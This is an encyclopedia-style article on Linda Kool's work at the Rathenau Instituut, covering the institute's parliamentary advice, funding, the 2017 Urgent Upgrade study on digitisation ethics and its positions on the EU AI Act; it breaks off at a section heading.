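# Linda Kool's research on digital society at the Rathenau Instituut

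## Linda Kool's role and how the Rathenau Instituut advises parliament

Linda Kool is a research coordinator at the Rathenau Instituut, a publicly funded institute in The Hague that studies how science and technology affect society and informs the Dutch parliament and the public about these effects. Kool studies digital technology, including artificial intelligence, robotics, surveillance technology and quantum computing. Nearly all of Kool's published work consists of reports written with colleagues on how these technologies affect people's privacy, equal treatment and autonomy, and what government could do about it.

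Kool studied social science informatics at the University of Amsterdam and followed a programme in European studies of society, science and technology in Maastricht and Oslo. According to the Rathenau Instituut's staff page, *Linda Kool MSc MA*, Kool then worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO on the social implications of innovations in information technology. Kool joined the Rathenau Instituut as a senior researcher in 2012 and now coordinates its research on digital society, a post that appears unchanged in 2026. Kool also sits on the digital transition committee of the Social and Economic Council (SER), an advisory body to the Dutch government, and on UNESCO's expert group on AI. *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), the institute's 2026 note for the new cabinet of prime minister Rob Jetten, lists Kool second among its fifteen authors.

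### Technology assessment and public values

The institute mainly does technology assessment, which is research into the social, ethical and legal effects of a technology, done to inform political decisions. If people talk to a chatbot every evening as if to a friend, for example, researchers might study how the habit affects their other friendships and whether the government should set limits on such products.

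The interior ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut for a programme of public dialogues on the digital future. The first results, on chatbot friends, appeared in *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* (2026) ("How many pixels is a hug?"). Researchers held two day-long citizens' panels with 48 participants each, and fourteen shorter sessions with about 130 people in places such as schools and libraries. Participants could accept a chatbot as a therapist if its use was temporary, a professional supervised it and its makers followed proven therapeutic guidelines. Digital friends and partners made them uneasy. They feared that users would become dependent and lose the skill of coping with disagreement or grief. The institute based its policy recommendations on these findings, including rules to limit the commercial exploitation of intimate relationships.

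Public values are what a society believes everyone should be able to count on, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and human dignity. These values can conflict. An age check on a website is meant to keep children safe, but it also requires adults to give up some privacy to prove their age. In its plans for the coming years, the Rathenau Instituut raises the harder question of how the police, the intelligence services and the military can balance new means of surveillance against public values. Researchers can show who gains and who loses from each option, but they cannot settle how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth, so the institute addresses its work to politicians.

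### From a commission on microchips to a legal task

The institute owes its name and purpose to a 1979 commission chaired by Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), a professor of experimental physics who had directed the Philips physics laboratory in Eindhoven. The minister for science policy wanted to know whether the microchip would cause mass unemployment or open up new economic opportunities. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *A lot can change in 35 years*, the commission's most important advice was that society should prepare for microelectronics in advance, citizens should help think about the consequences, and researchers should systematically study the social meaning of technology. Disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction made this advice more pressing.

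In 1986 the minister of education and science founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment. It took the name Rathenau Instituut on 2 June 1994, according to the institute's *How do we determine our research themes?*

A ministerial decree published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2009) requires the Rathenau Instituut to contribute to public debate and political judgement on issues that arise from science and technology, including their ethical, social, cultural and legal aspects. For the political part, the decree names both chambers of the Dutch parliament, the Senate and the House, and the European Parliament as audiences. The institute helps members of parliament form a view and leaves the decision to them. Its second task is to improve understanding of how the science system works, which is why it also publishes figures on research spending.

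### How a study comes about

The Rathenau Instituut works for parliament both on request and on its own initiative. Ministries, other governments and public organisations can also commission research, according to its *About us* page. The institute's own projects follow a work programme set by its board. A motion in the Senate led to *Urgent upgrade* by Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017). The General Intelligence and Security Service, a government agency, requested the study that became *Signals for the Future* by Wals, Karstens and colleagues (2025).

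A recent request from the House shows the procedure. On 10 September 2025 the committee for digital affairs proposed a study of recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts a user sees, and their possible role in election interference. Two weeks later the House's presidium, which manages its business, put the proposal to the full House for approval. The first findings reached parliament in November, after that autumn's election and about ten weeks after the proposal, but they did not answer the House's original question. According to the Rathenau Instituut's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), outsiders can hardly establish whether coordinated interference took place without internal data from platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. The researchers pointed out that members could ask the platforms to publish their own post-election evaluations.

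The researchers who do such work form small teams within a staff of about sixty. PublicSpaces' *Mariette van Huijstee*, a conference biography of one of Kool's fellow coordinators, describes a coordinator as the leader of one of these teams. Coordinators also represent the research outside the institute. Van Huijstee took part in a House round table on the government's digital sovereignty, its control over the digital services it relies on. Rinie van Est, another coordinator, joined an advisory and steering group for a ministry's plan to digitise the energy system.

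The Rathenau Instituut advises parliament in different formats, depending on the occasion. A report presents a full study, such as *De prijs van gratis internet* ("The price of free internet"), the 144-page report on online tracking that Kool co-wrote, published in 2025. A Rathenau Scan surveys an emerging technology. The 77-page Scan on neurotechnology, from February 2025, covers the devices and their market, possible uses, risks to public values, existing policy and options for changing that policy.

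A message to parliament (*Bericht aan het parlement*) is much shorter, and the institute times it to a particular debate or bill. The Rathenau Instituut's *Herziening van de Wiv 2017*, on the revision of the intelligence services act, appeared on 20 August 2026, two weeks before a House committee was to debate the services. In it, the institute complains that the revision had been off the agenda for some time and makes a few recommendations, such as setting limits on the use of new data sources. A position paper accompanies an appearance in person. The institute presented one at the round table on digital sovereignty, and members then questioned its representatives. The distinction between these two formats is loose, since the institute lists its contribution to that round table under messages to parliament.

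Much of the advice is never published. In a leaflet for members of parliament, the Rathenau Instituut (2023) offers to present its research to party groups and to assist rapporteurs, the members a committee assigns to follow a subject. In April 2025 its researchers taught a session on AI in education at a closed breakfast for members of two House committees.

### State funding and the claim of independence

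The Rathenau Instituut describes itself as independent and gets most of its money from the education ministry, whose base funding provided €6.021 million of its €7.143 million income in 2025, or 84 per cent. External projects brought in another €1.096 million. The institute reports this as 18 per cent of its base funding, up from 14 per cent the year before, and aims to stay below 20 per cent. Measured against total income, the share was 15 per cent.

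The ceiling keeps the institute from depending too heavily on clients who pay for particular studies. It doesn't reduce the institute's dependence on the state and may increase it, because the ministry's share of the budget grows when commissions bring in less. Many of the clients are also public bodies, and the external money came from the European Union, ministries and research funders, among others. The institute therefore has a reason to go easy on the government, whether or not it does.

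A case from November 2026 illustrates this worry. Belleman and Bergshoeff (2026) report in *Meten is weten* that education minister Rianne Letschert had asked the institute whether international rankings of academic freedom give an accurate picture of the Netherlands, which had scored below most EU countries in one of them. Her ministry funds the institute and had a stake in the answer. The institute found that the rankings give a mixed and sometimes contradictory picture, and called for a national monitor. The finding makes the poor score somewhat less damaging, but the outcome is hard to read as a favour to the minister because a permanent monitor could also embarrass her successors.

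Several safeguards address this worry. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from the European network EPTA, notes that the founding decree guarantees the institute's autonomy, including in financial matters. The minister appoints the board members, but the sitting members nominate them. The institute also draws up its own work programme, which the minister must forward to both chambers. However, in the Ministerie van OCW's *Aanbieding werkprogramma Rathenau Instituut aan Eerste en Tweede Kamer*, a note on the 2025–2026 programme, officials advised the minister to agree to the programme itself as well as the covering letters. This step may be a formality, but the minister could use it to object.

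The right to publish is the main protection for commissioned work. Before accepting an external project, the institute checks that it fits the tasks in the decree and that the conditions are acceptable, including whether it can publish the results. A client therefore cannot simply suppress unwelcome findings, but it still chooses the question and can leave out awkward issues.

Outside reviews provide a less frequent check. The Buitendijk committee produced the *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022*, which followed the *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017). Such evaluations date back to at least 1999. The education ministry both funds the institute and commissioned the latest evaluation, although it did send the committee's findings to the House with the minister's response (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2023). After the evaluation, the institute replaced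 its single programme council with six sounding boards, which include "critical friends" from outside. It also agreed to a quality review every two years, in which external academics and users of its research judge a selection of its work.

The institute's behaviour towards its funder is probably better evidence of its independence than any of these arrangements. In January 2025 three parties in the House used one of its reports, on programmes of the research council NWO, to question the education minister about cuts and the stability of research funding. That May the institute published figures showing government spending on research and development falling from €9.7 billion in 2024 to €8.4 billion in 2029. Both publications must have been inconvenient for the ministry, yet the institute's base funding has risen every year since 2021. These examples come from the institute's own annual report,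 which naturally presents it favourably. They still suggest that the institute can publish freely, though it is less certain that its work is free from the state's priorities, at least when the work is commissioned.

### What joint authorship lets a reader attribute to Kool

Kool's name appears on many of these publications, almost always with co-authors. *De stand van digitaal Nederland* ("The state of the digital Netherlands"), an overview by Kool, Hamer and colleagues (2021), has eleven authors, and its preferred citation gives the institute as the author, with the individual names in brackets. Its claims are therefore joint, and it would be wrong to attribute them to Kool or any other author alone.

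The order of names hints at roles. In the 2021 overview, Kool and Jurriën Hamer come first and everyone else follows in alphabetical order, which suggests that these two led the work. On *De prijs van gratis internet* and *Signals for the Future*, Kool comes last among the main authors. Van Huijstee is also last on three reports from 2025, so the last position may well mark the coordinator who supervised the project. Even if it does, the order doesn't show who wrote a given chapter or first thought of a recommendation, only that Kool helped to produce the report and put a name to its conclusions.

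Pieces that Kool wrote with one co-author are closer to Kool's own thinking, but the views in them are still shared. *De coronapandemie en de noodzaak van waardevol digitaliseren* (van Est and Kool, 2021), an essay on the coronavirus pandemic, describes the growing influence of large technology companies and the "data hunger" of companies, governments and citizens. In January 2025, Kool and the researcher Bo Hijstek argued in the newspaper *Trouw* that the government should make a "data codicil" possible. Like a donor codicil, it would let people record in advance whether anyone may turn them into a chatbot after their death. Only an interview, a speech or a text under Kool's name alone can support a statement about what Kool alone thinks.

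## Urgent Upgrade and the Senate's question, 2014–2017

### The Gerkens motion

*Urgent Upgrade* began with a question from the Senate. On 23 September 2014 senators debated privacy and the oversight of the intelligence services. In autumn 2013 the newspaper NRC had reported, citing documents leaked by the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, that the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service had hacked internet forums and intercepted the data of everyone who took part. During the debate Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion on a broader subject, the Internet of Things, which covers everyday objects, from fridges to cars, that collect data and exchange it online.

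Gerkens, Franken and colleagues (2014), in *Motie van het lid Gerkens c.s*, called this development unstoppable and expected it to bring both opportunities and threats. They wrote that its effects were social, legal and psychological as well as technological. They asked the government to have the Rathenau Instituut study whether a committee should advise on the ethics of digitisation, the spread of digital technology through society. Senators from six parties signed the motion. The Senate adopted it on 7 October, with only the Party for Freedom (PVV) voting against, according to the Senate (Eerste Kamer) website.

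The interior ministry commissioned the study a year later, in September 2015. Linda Kool, Jelte Timmer, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote it, and the institute published it in February 2017. Kool and colleagues took the senators' question about a new committee to mean that they doubted whether the existing laws, regulators and institutions could cope, so the study had to examine that doubt. This broad reading influenced the answer, because anyone who surveys the whole governance system, meaning all the bodies and rules that steer a technology, is likely to find more gaps than one committee could fill.

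### How the study worked

*Urgent Upgrade* began with a literature review of eight fields of technology, two in each of four spheres of life. The material sphere contained robotics and the Internet of Things. The biological sphere contained biometrics, which identifies people by features such as the face or voice, and persuasive technology, which is designed to change behaviour. In the socio-cultural sphere, one field was digital platforms such as Uber, and the other combined social media with virtual and augmented reality. The digital sphere contained artificial intelligence as one field and big data and algorithms as the other.

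For each field, they searched academic databases for work published since 2010, combining the name of the technology with words such as "ethical", "moral" and "normative". Each search produced about 100 publications, which they cut to the 20 to 40 most relevant. They also took examples from the news. The four authors published a version of this review as a journal article in 2018.

Such search terms are designed to find problems, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on undesirable effects. The review shows what worried scholars at the time, but not how often the harms occurred or whether a technology's benefits outweighed them.

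The other half of the study examined which institutions handled which issues. The authors first reviewed half a century of Dutch policy on information technology, biotechnology, medical research on people and animal experiments, from which they derived a framework of four domains (fundamental rights, science, society, and politics and administration). Within politics, they distinguished agenda-setting, policymaking and implementation. They then used desk research, up to October 2016, to list what ministries, regulators, advisory councils, companies and campaign groups were doing about each issue. They discussed the subject with outside experts and presented their results to a supervisory committee of six.

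### Measuring, analysing and intervening

Kool and colleagues describe the new phase of digitisation as a feedback loop. For example, a smart thermostat measures the temperature in a house, software analyses when the occupants are usually home, and the system adjusts the heating. The change produces new measurements, and the loop starts again. Earlier digitisation mainly involved collecting data, whereas companies and governments can now analyse data and act on them immediately.

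In the loop, collecting data affects privacy, analysing them can lead to unfair or inexplicable judgements, and intervening can limit people's freedom to choose. Dutch data protection law concentrated on collection, although the other two steps also raised concerns. The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the cabinet on long-term questions, had pointed out this mismatch in 2016.

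The loop can mislead its users when an intervention changes what they measure next. One of the report's examples is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to select where extra police should go. Officers who patrol a district more heavily record more offences there, so the software predicts more crime in that district.

For example, suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send six patrols to district A and four to district B. If each patrol records ten offences, the records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Software that divides the next ten patrols in proportion to these records will again send six to A and four to B, with the same result. The records seem to justify the uneven split that produced them.

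Under this rule, any starting division of patrols persists. A split of eight and two would give records of 80 and 20 offences. The gap grows if the software reacts more strongly, for example by moving one more patrol each year to the district with the higher count. After one such move, the records would be 70 and 30. The police could find the error by dividing the recorded offences by the number of patrols, which gives ten in both districts.

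The example assumes that a sixth patrol finds as many offences as the first. If each extra patrol finds fewer than the last, A's lead in the records shrinks and the software gradually evens out the patrols. Offences that victims report also depend less on where the police drive. The self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore not certain, and Kool and colleagues say only that such software can create one.

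### Seven topics

The literature review produced seven recurring topics. Kool and colleagues illustrate them with cases such as these:

| Topic | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Samsung warned buyers of a smart television that it could capture private conversations nearby and send them to another company. |
| Autonomy | A smart fridge could replace its owner's favourite cheese with a low-fat one because a sensor had measured high cholesterol. |
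| Safety and security | In 2011 the hacker Barnaby Jack showed that he could take over a friend's insulin pump and give a fatal dose. |
| Control over technology | A burned-out smart lamp in Berlin sent so many messages that the whole house stopped responding, including the heating. |
| Human dignity | Care robots that feed and lift patients could make them feel like objects. |
| Equity and equality | Women looking for work saw fewer advertisements for senior posts than men with similar profiles. |
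| Balances of power | Amazon removed books by George Orwell from customers' e-readers because of a copyright dispute. |

Some of these cases had happened, while others, such as the fridge and the care robots, were possibilities. The topics can also conflict. Experts cited in the study expected compulsory speed limiters in cars to reduce road deaths in Europe by 20 per cent, but the devices would take a decision away from drivers. The list helps politicians notice such a conflict but includes no rule for settling it.

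The topics also differ in their legal basis. The Dutch Constitution protects privacy and equal treatment. Human dignity and safety appear in international treaties, but not in the Constitution. Neither the treaties nor the Constitution explicitly mentions autonomy, control over technology or equal power relations, although Kool and colleagues think these values can follow from recognised rights.

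### Five blind spots

A blind spot, in *Urgent Upgrade*, is a part of the governance system where nobody deals adequately with a known problem. Kool and colleagues identified five:

- **Policy and political debate.** Ministries rarely turned new ethical issues into coordinated policy, and parliament tended to debate them only after an incident.
- **Fundamental rights.** Dutch discussions covered privacy, confidential communication and free expression, but paid little attention to what robotics and AI meant for other rights.
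- **Regulators.** They needed more capacity and better coordination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the contact point for discrimination, did not yet discuss technology in its strategic plan.
- **Companies.** Few took lasting responsibility for the social effects of their products. Google had set up an ethics committee for AI but had revealed nothing about its role or members.
- **Opposing voices.** Groups such as Bits of Freedom campaigned effectively on privacy, but no established Dutch organisation did the same for AI or robotics.

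Scientists and advisory councils had already raised most of the seven topics. The difficulty was turning this advice into policy, which matters when judging whether another advisory committee would help.

*Urgent Upgrade* argued that privacy and security were better governed than other issues because established institutions dealt with them. The Data Protection Authority had gained the power to impose heavier fines in January 2016, when companies also became obliged to report data leaks. A stricter European data protection regulation was on its way. The National Cyber Security Centre worked on digital security, and members of parliament regularly asked questions about both subjects. A controversial census had drawn attention to privacy as early as 1971, and privacy entered the Constitution in 1983. Supervision of autonomy, human dignity and unequal power was much less developed.

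This comparison measures institutional activity, so the finding about privacy means only that somebody was responsible for it, not that people were well protected. Kool and colleagues themselves doubt that asking users for consent can work when dozens of devices in a home collect data.

### The case against a committee

Kool and colleagues shared the Senate's concerns but did not recommend a committee. They argued that a committee could not close the blind spots, that others would "park" difficult issues with it, and that they had already done much of its groundwork in their own study.

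The English edition says a committee would be unable to close the blind spots "by its very nature", while the Dutch original, *Opwaarderen* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), says only that a committee alone could not do so. The weaker claim is easy to accept, since advisers cannot fine a company or force ministries to cooperate. But a national debate, which Kool and her colleagues did recommend, cannot do these things either. The Senate had asked whether a committee was desirable, and a committee could be desirable even if other measures were also needed.

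The study's history offers evidence on both sides. In 2000 the Franken Committee proposed changes to the Constitution for the digital age. The government accepted most of them but withdrew its proposals in 2004, after sharp criticism from the Council of State, which advises on legislation. At a 2006 conference on a national ethics council for biotechnology, most participants saw no added value in one. However, the institute grew out of the Rathenau Commission, and local committees that began reviewing medical research in the 1970s without a legal basis received one in 1998.

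A better argument against another advisory committee is that it would have strengthened the part of the system that worked best. *Urgent Upgrade* found that advice was already plentiful. The objection is weaker against a committee with powers of investigation. In 2016 the British innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission that could obtain information about how algorithms work.

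The worry about parking is also plausible, because a pending report gives a ministry a respectable reason to wait. But any study can provide that reason, including *Urgent Upgrade*. Almost three and a half years passed between the motion and the cabinet's full response, in which the cabinet announced that it would ask the WRR for advice on AI and public values. The WRR's report appeared in 2021, and the cabinet answered it in October 2022 (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The cabinet took other measures in the meantime, but doing without an ethics committee did not prevent long waits for advice.

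The study had already mapped the issues and the gaps, so a temporary committee with the same task would have repeated much of it. A permanent committee could have kept this overview up to date. The study called for parliament to check regularly for new blind spots, and the institute partly met this need with a follow-up, *Doelgericht digitaliseren*, in September 2018.

The institute also had a stake in the answer, because a permanent committee would have done some of the same work. Kool and colleagues credit the institute with the most systematic attention to digitisation among the advisory bodies they surveyed, though none of their five proposals gives it a new task by name. This possible interest does not make their argument wrong. The three reasons make a good case against relying on a committee, but a weaker one against including it in a wider programme.

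### Five proposed actions

Kool and colleagues proposed five actions for government, companies and civil society, rather than a committee. The government would start by forming a working group of officials from different ministries to coordinate existing policies and write a cabinet-wide vision on the ethics of digitisation. The group would also explore whether fundamental rights needed better protection, and follow European discussions on the subject. The Council of Europe had drawn up a separate treaty for biomedicine in 1997, and members of its Parliamentary Assembly were now considering whether digital technology needed one too.

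Regulators would work out how far their existing powers covered the new issues and agree who was responsible for what. The authors did not assume that this required new laws or a new regulator. They wanted the government to help by setting conditions for the software that public services buy. A hospital or court could then require a supplier to let inspectors examine how its system reaches a decision.

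Urgent Upgrade proposes that companies, government and civil society sign a Digitisation Agreement, modelled on the Dutch Energy Agreement. Companies would accept a duty of care for human rights and turn it into codes of conduct. They could also assess the ethical effects of a product while developing it, as some already did for privacy. The plan's weakness is that it depends on the consent of companies, some of which profit from the practices at issue. The report responds that companies need public trust, and that innovations can fail without it.

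A national debate would address the issues that had so far received little public attention. It was meant to support technological citizenship, a concept van Est had developed. Technological citizens understand how technology influences their lives, can decide which technologies to use, and take part in democratic decisions about them. For example, they would know that a social media feed selects posts based on their earlier behaviour, and could then look for another service or support rules on how companies select posts.

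This ideal is hard to live up to. In 2017 the WRR warned that the government increasingly expected citizens to be self-reliant, although their capacity for this was limited. Even people who understand privacy policies may not have time to read one for every device. But this objection mainly concerns individual choice, as citizens who cannot manage all their devices can still vote for stricter rules.

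Finally, both chambers of parliament would hold regular debates on digitisation. In a message to parliament, the Rathenau Instituut (2018) said these debates should cut across committees, because digitisation affects every part of life. Members could then monitor whether the protection of public values was improving.

### The cabinet's response and what followed

A House committee asked for a cabinet response on 22 February 2017, less than two weeks after the minister received the report. The minister replied on 4 April in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2017) and mentioned the timing of the report, which had come out shortly before a general election. Ollongren (2018) gave the next cabinet's full response on 9 March 2018 in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, and also responded there to a second Rathenau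 report, on human rights and robots, which the institute had written for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly.

Ollongren, the interior minister, accepted much of the diagnosis but did not announce an ethics committee. She and the institute disagreed mainly about the law. In the human rights report, the institute had said that legal systems were often unprepared for new technologies. Ollongren replied that the Constitution and human rights treaties contain open norms, which courts and lawmakers can apply to new situations. The European data protection regulation would also give people a right to human intervention in automated decisions with serious consequences. She conceded that the law might still need changes, and commissioned research on algorithms and human rights.

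This reply is more convincing for privacy than for autonomy or unequal power, which the Constitution and treaties do not explicitly mention. Open norms help only if people can find out that software has harmed them and can go to court. But Kool and colleagues had also said that existing rules would sometimes be enough, so the two sides were closer than the exchange suggests.

The cabinet's clearest commitment was to raise the Data Protection Authority's budget by €5 million in 2018 and by another €2 million from 2019, which would almost double it. The money went to privacy, which Urgent Upgrade had described as the best-governed area already. It could still help with other issues, because the authority also supervises the use of personal data in automated decisions.

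Ollongren also promised a national digitalisation strategy and the working group, which the interior ministry would lead. The strategy was ready by September 2018, when the House held a round table on it. In comments for that meeting, the WRR (2018) praised the strategy's overview of economic opportunities but noted that it mentioned threats only in passing and left fundamental rights and ethics to the last chapter. The government had begun to coordinate its policy but did not yet put public values first.

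For the public debate, the cabinet chose a series of dialogues organised by different ministries, along with campaigns and courses on digital skills. When the trade publication Computable reported on the 2018 follow-up, Melanie Peters, the institute's director, saw much awareness but only separate actions. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* (2019) again called for stronger supervision and technological citizenship, so the institute apparently considered both unfinished. The cabinet's response did not include the Digitisation Agreement, so it contained no corresponding commitment to address the blind spot about companies.

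The cabinet could not promise regular parliamentary debates, since each chamber sets its own agenda. By 2025 both chambers had a standing committee for digitisation. The Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025) records the Senate committee's correspondence with the education minister about another Gerkens motion, on digital literacy in teacher training. The Nederlands kabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport 'De prijs van gratis internet' Rathenau Instituut* (2025) refers to the House's committee for digital affairs. Many other developments could explain these committees, so they cannot simply be attributed to *Urgent Upgrade*. They give digitisation a regular place in parliament, but other committees may then leave the subject to them, which is the risk that Kool and colleagues saw in an ethics committee.

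## From general principles to rules for AI, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022 the Rathenau Instituut moved from invoking public values in general terms towards making specific legal demands. In 2018, for example, Kool and two colleagues noted that facial recognition had not reached the Dutch political agenda. By 2021 the institute wanted parliament to press for a ban on using it to identify people in public spaces.

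### Two reports from 2018

Kool, Dujso and van Est reviewed Dutch policy from January 2017 to June 2018 in the Rathenau Instituut's *Directed digitalisation* (2018), the follow-up to *Urgent Upgrade*. They found that the government now had working policies on privacy and security, but had not yet taken specific measures on discrimination, loss of autonomy or the transparency of algorithms. They recommended five actions, which were to start innovation from public values, adopt one agenda for ethical issues, strengthen regulators, make companies take responsibility and help citizens take part. Most of this repeated the 2017 advice, which already included asking companies to consider public values from the first stages of product development.

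Hamer and Kool (2018) collected seventeen blog posts by philosophers and practitioners in *Decent Digitisation* and drew four virtues from them: personalisation, modesty about what technology can do, transparency and responsibility. In one post, a director of the benefits agency UWV described how the agency had made clients communicate online, partly to save money. Many could not manage, so the agency kept letters, telephone calls and appointments available. This is personalisation in practice, but the agency is free to abandon it when money is short again unless clients have a legal right to a paper letter.

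### Limits on monitoring at work

In *Valued at work*, Das, de Jong and Kool (2020) examined how employers monitor their staff with data, algorithms and AI. They warned against excessive monitoring and wrote that digital tools should support people in their work, not turn them into robots. They asked employers, employees and the government to set limits.

Such limits matter because software can produce a wrong judgement from correct measurements. Suppose a call centre records the length of every call and ranks its staff by their average call time. An employee who takes the most difficult calls will look slow, although the callers may be better served.

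Software that learns from past decisions can also repeat their biases. Catholijn Jonker, a professor of AI in Delft and Leiden, explained this to senators in October 2021, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2021). Such a system uses patterns in old data to calculate, for example, the chance that an applicant suits a job. When Amazon tried to automate part of its recruitment this way, the system selected too few people from minorities because earlier recruiters had done the same. Jonker said that leaving out names or postcodes is not enough, because other details can still reveal which group a person belongs to.

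Employees can't easily set limits on monitoring by themselves. They may fear losing their jobs if they refuse to be monitored, so consent offers little protection. This is a good reason to involve the government as well as employers and staff.

### The state of the digital Netherlands in 2021

*De stand van digitaal Nederland*, a 2021 report by Kool and colleagues, reviews eight areas: democracy, the data economy, digital infrastructure, government, energy, education, medical data and immersive technology such as virtual reality. Because it brings together the institute's earlier studies, it summarizes the institute's position and does not test it independently.

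They found that the cabinet had an AI action plan, professional groups had ethical codes, and the health and energy sectors had agreements on sharing data. But these measures were too weak or relied too much on voluntary action to solve the problems. Digital networks were hardly safer than before. Just before the 2021 school year, criminals hacked ROC Mondriaan, a college in The Hague, and put stolen data about staff and students online when the college refused to pay. Self-regulation had done too little against disinformation.

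Public bodies were also losing control to their suppliers. Google and Apple had temporarily blocked the British government's coronavirus app, and schools increasingly relied on large technology companies whose software influences how teachers teach.

Kool and colleagues set three priorities for the next cabinet. The cabinet should adopt strong laws and supervision, and prepare them for coming technologies such as speech recognition. Parliament should regularly check whether digital systems in public services deliver the benefits their supporters promised. Teachers, care workers, police officers and citizens should have more say over the systems they deal with. Kool and colleagues leave the hardest choices to politicians, such as how much a safer network may cost and what a school should be able to decide for itself.

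### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and human rights. *Beantwoording schriftelijk overleg BNC-fiches AI en reactie brief Rathenau Instituut* (Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues, 2021), the Dutch government's answers to questions from the House, lists four levels of risk.

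| Risk | Rule in the proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A ban | Certain social scores that governments give to citizens |
| High | Strict requirements and an assessment before the system enters the market | Software that selects job applicants |
| Limited | A duty to inform people | A customer service chatbot |
| Minimal or none | No new obligations | A spam filter |

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already falls under European safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in an annex. The provider must then manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. The level of risk depends much more on what people use the software for than on how technically sophisticated it is. Face-matching software that sorts holiday photographs poses little risk, but the same technique can be high-risk when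 the police use it.

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. Companies that violate the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, slightly more than the Commission had proposed. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules took effect in August 2025.

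### Seven demands for a stricter law

The Rathenau Instituut's *Zeven aandachtspunten voor de AI-verordening* ("Seven points of attention for the AI Act") is a message to parliament dated 6 September 2021. It lists no authors, so its demands are the institute's and not Kool's in particular. Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues (2021) answered each point for the government on 15 October, in *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, Justitie en Veiligheid*. Many other groups wanted similar changes, so the institute may have had little influence even where the final law matches its demands.

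**Unconscious influence.** The proposal banned "subliminal" techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The institute thought the term unclear and objected that the ban left out political microtargeting, which uses personal data to aim messages at small groups of voters. The government agreed that the wording should be clear and that other kinds of harm exist. The adopted Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and covers significant harm of any kind. A separate 2024 regulation restricts using personal data to target political advertising. Together these rules address many of the institute's objections, although it will be hard to prove that a technique changed somebody's decision and caused the harm.

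A second ban protected children and people with disabilities from AI that exploits their vulnerability. The institute wanted it to cover all the groups in equal treatment law, including those defined by sex, religion or sexual orientation. The government also wanted to protect more groups. The final text adds people in a specific social or economic situation, and its preamble mentions extreme poverty and ethnic and religious minorities, but this is narrower than what the institute requested. The institute's argument about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, was weak. It cited estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of them are pornography made without consent, mostly of women. These women suffer serious harm, but the ban covers AI that influences the behaviour of vulnerable people, and deepfake software does not influence the behaviour of the women it depicts.

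The proposal would have barred a government from using a social score to treat people badly in a context "unrelated" to the one in which it had collected the data. The institute asked when contexts are unrelated, and whether a new law could declare them related. This question mattered in the Netherlands, where a court had stopped SyRI, a system that combined government data to find possible benefit fraud. The Dutch government considered the text precise enough in principle. The adopted Act keeps the disputed wording but extends the ban to companies.

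The proposal banned the police from identifying people in public in real time, for example with facial recognition, except to find victims, prevent attacks or trace suspects of serious crimes. The institute replied that there is always a missing child or a suspect to find, so the cameras would be installed anyway and the police could later use them for other purposes. It pointed to Dutch number-plate cameras, which had photographed drivers and passengers for years without a legal basis. It wanted a broad ban that also covered companies and private citizens.

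This was the clearest disagreement. Blok and colleagues called a general ban neither necessary nor desirable, since privacy law already left little room for such systems. They added that the exceptions did not give the Dutch police permission to use the systems. The final law is closer to the government's view. It keeps the exceptions, but police can use them only if national law allows it, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. These conditions make misuse less likely, but they do less about the institute's other worry, that people behave differently when they might be watched, because nobody can tell from the street whether a camera is identifying faces.

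The institute wanted the AI Act's high-risk list to cover more uses in public services such as healthcare, as well as deepfakes and emotion recognition. It doubted that emotion recognition works at all, because a facial expression is not the same as an emotion. The government agreed that emotion recognition might need stricter conditions, and wanted to wait for a study on deepfakes. The Act went further than the institute by banning emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other uses are high-risk. The 2024 list also includes the triage of emergency patients, but not deepfakes.

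**Benefits to society.** The institute argued that judging whether a risk is acceptable requires knowing whether the system works. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 welfare recipients commit fraud. Software flags 80 of them, along with 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest recipients, which is 495 people. It classifies almost 95 per cent of recipients correctly, yet 86 per cent of those it flags are innocent. Still, checking 575 recipients at random would find only about six fraudsters. Whether the software is worth using therefore depends on how an investigation would affect the 495 innocent people and whether another method would work as well.

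Blok and colleagues called this a good point and promised to consider it. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and requires many public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. It does not generally require proof that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, so a government can comply and still buy software that achieves very little.

The institute supported the duty to label chatbots and deepfakes but considered it insufficient. A job applicant who learns that software is reading their emotions during an interview can hardly object, and a labelled deepfake can still do damage. The institute wanted fewer exceptions and an accessible way to complain and obtain redress. The government defended an exception for law enforcement, which the Act retains. People can now complain to a regulator and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision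 in which a high-risk system played a part. Compensation is less certain. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### The objection that rules burden innovation

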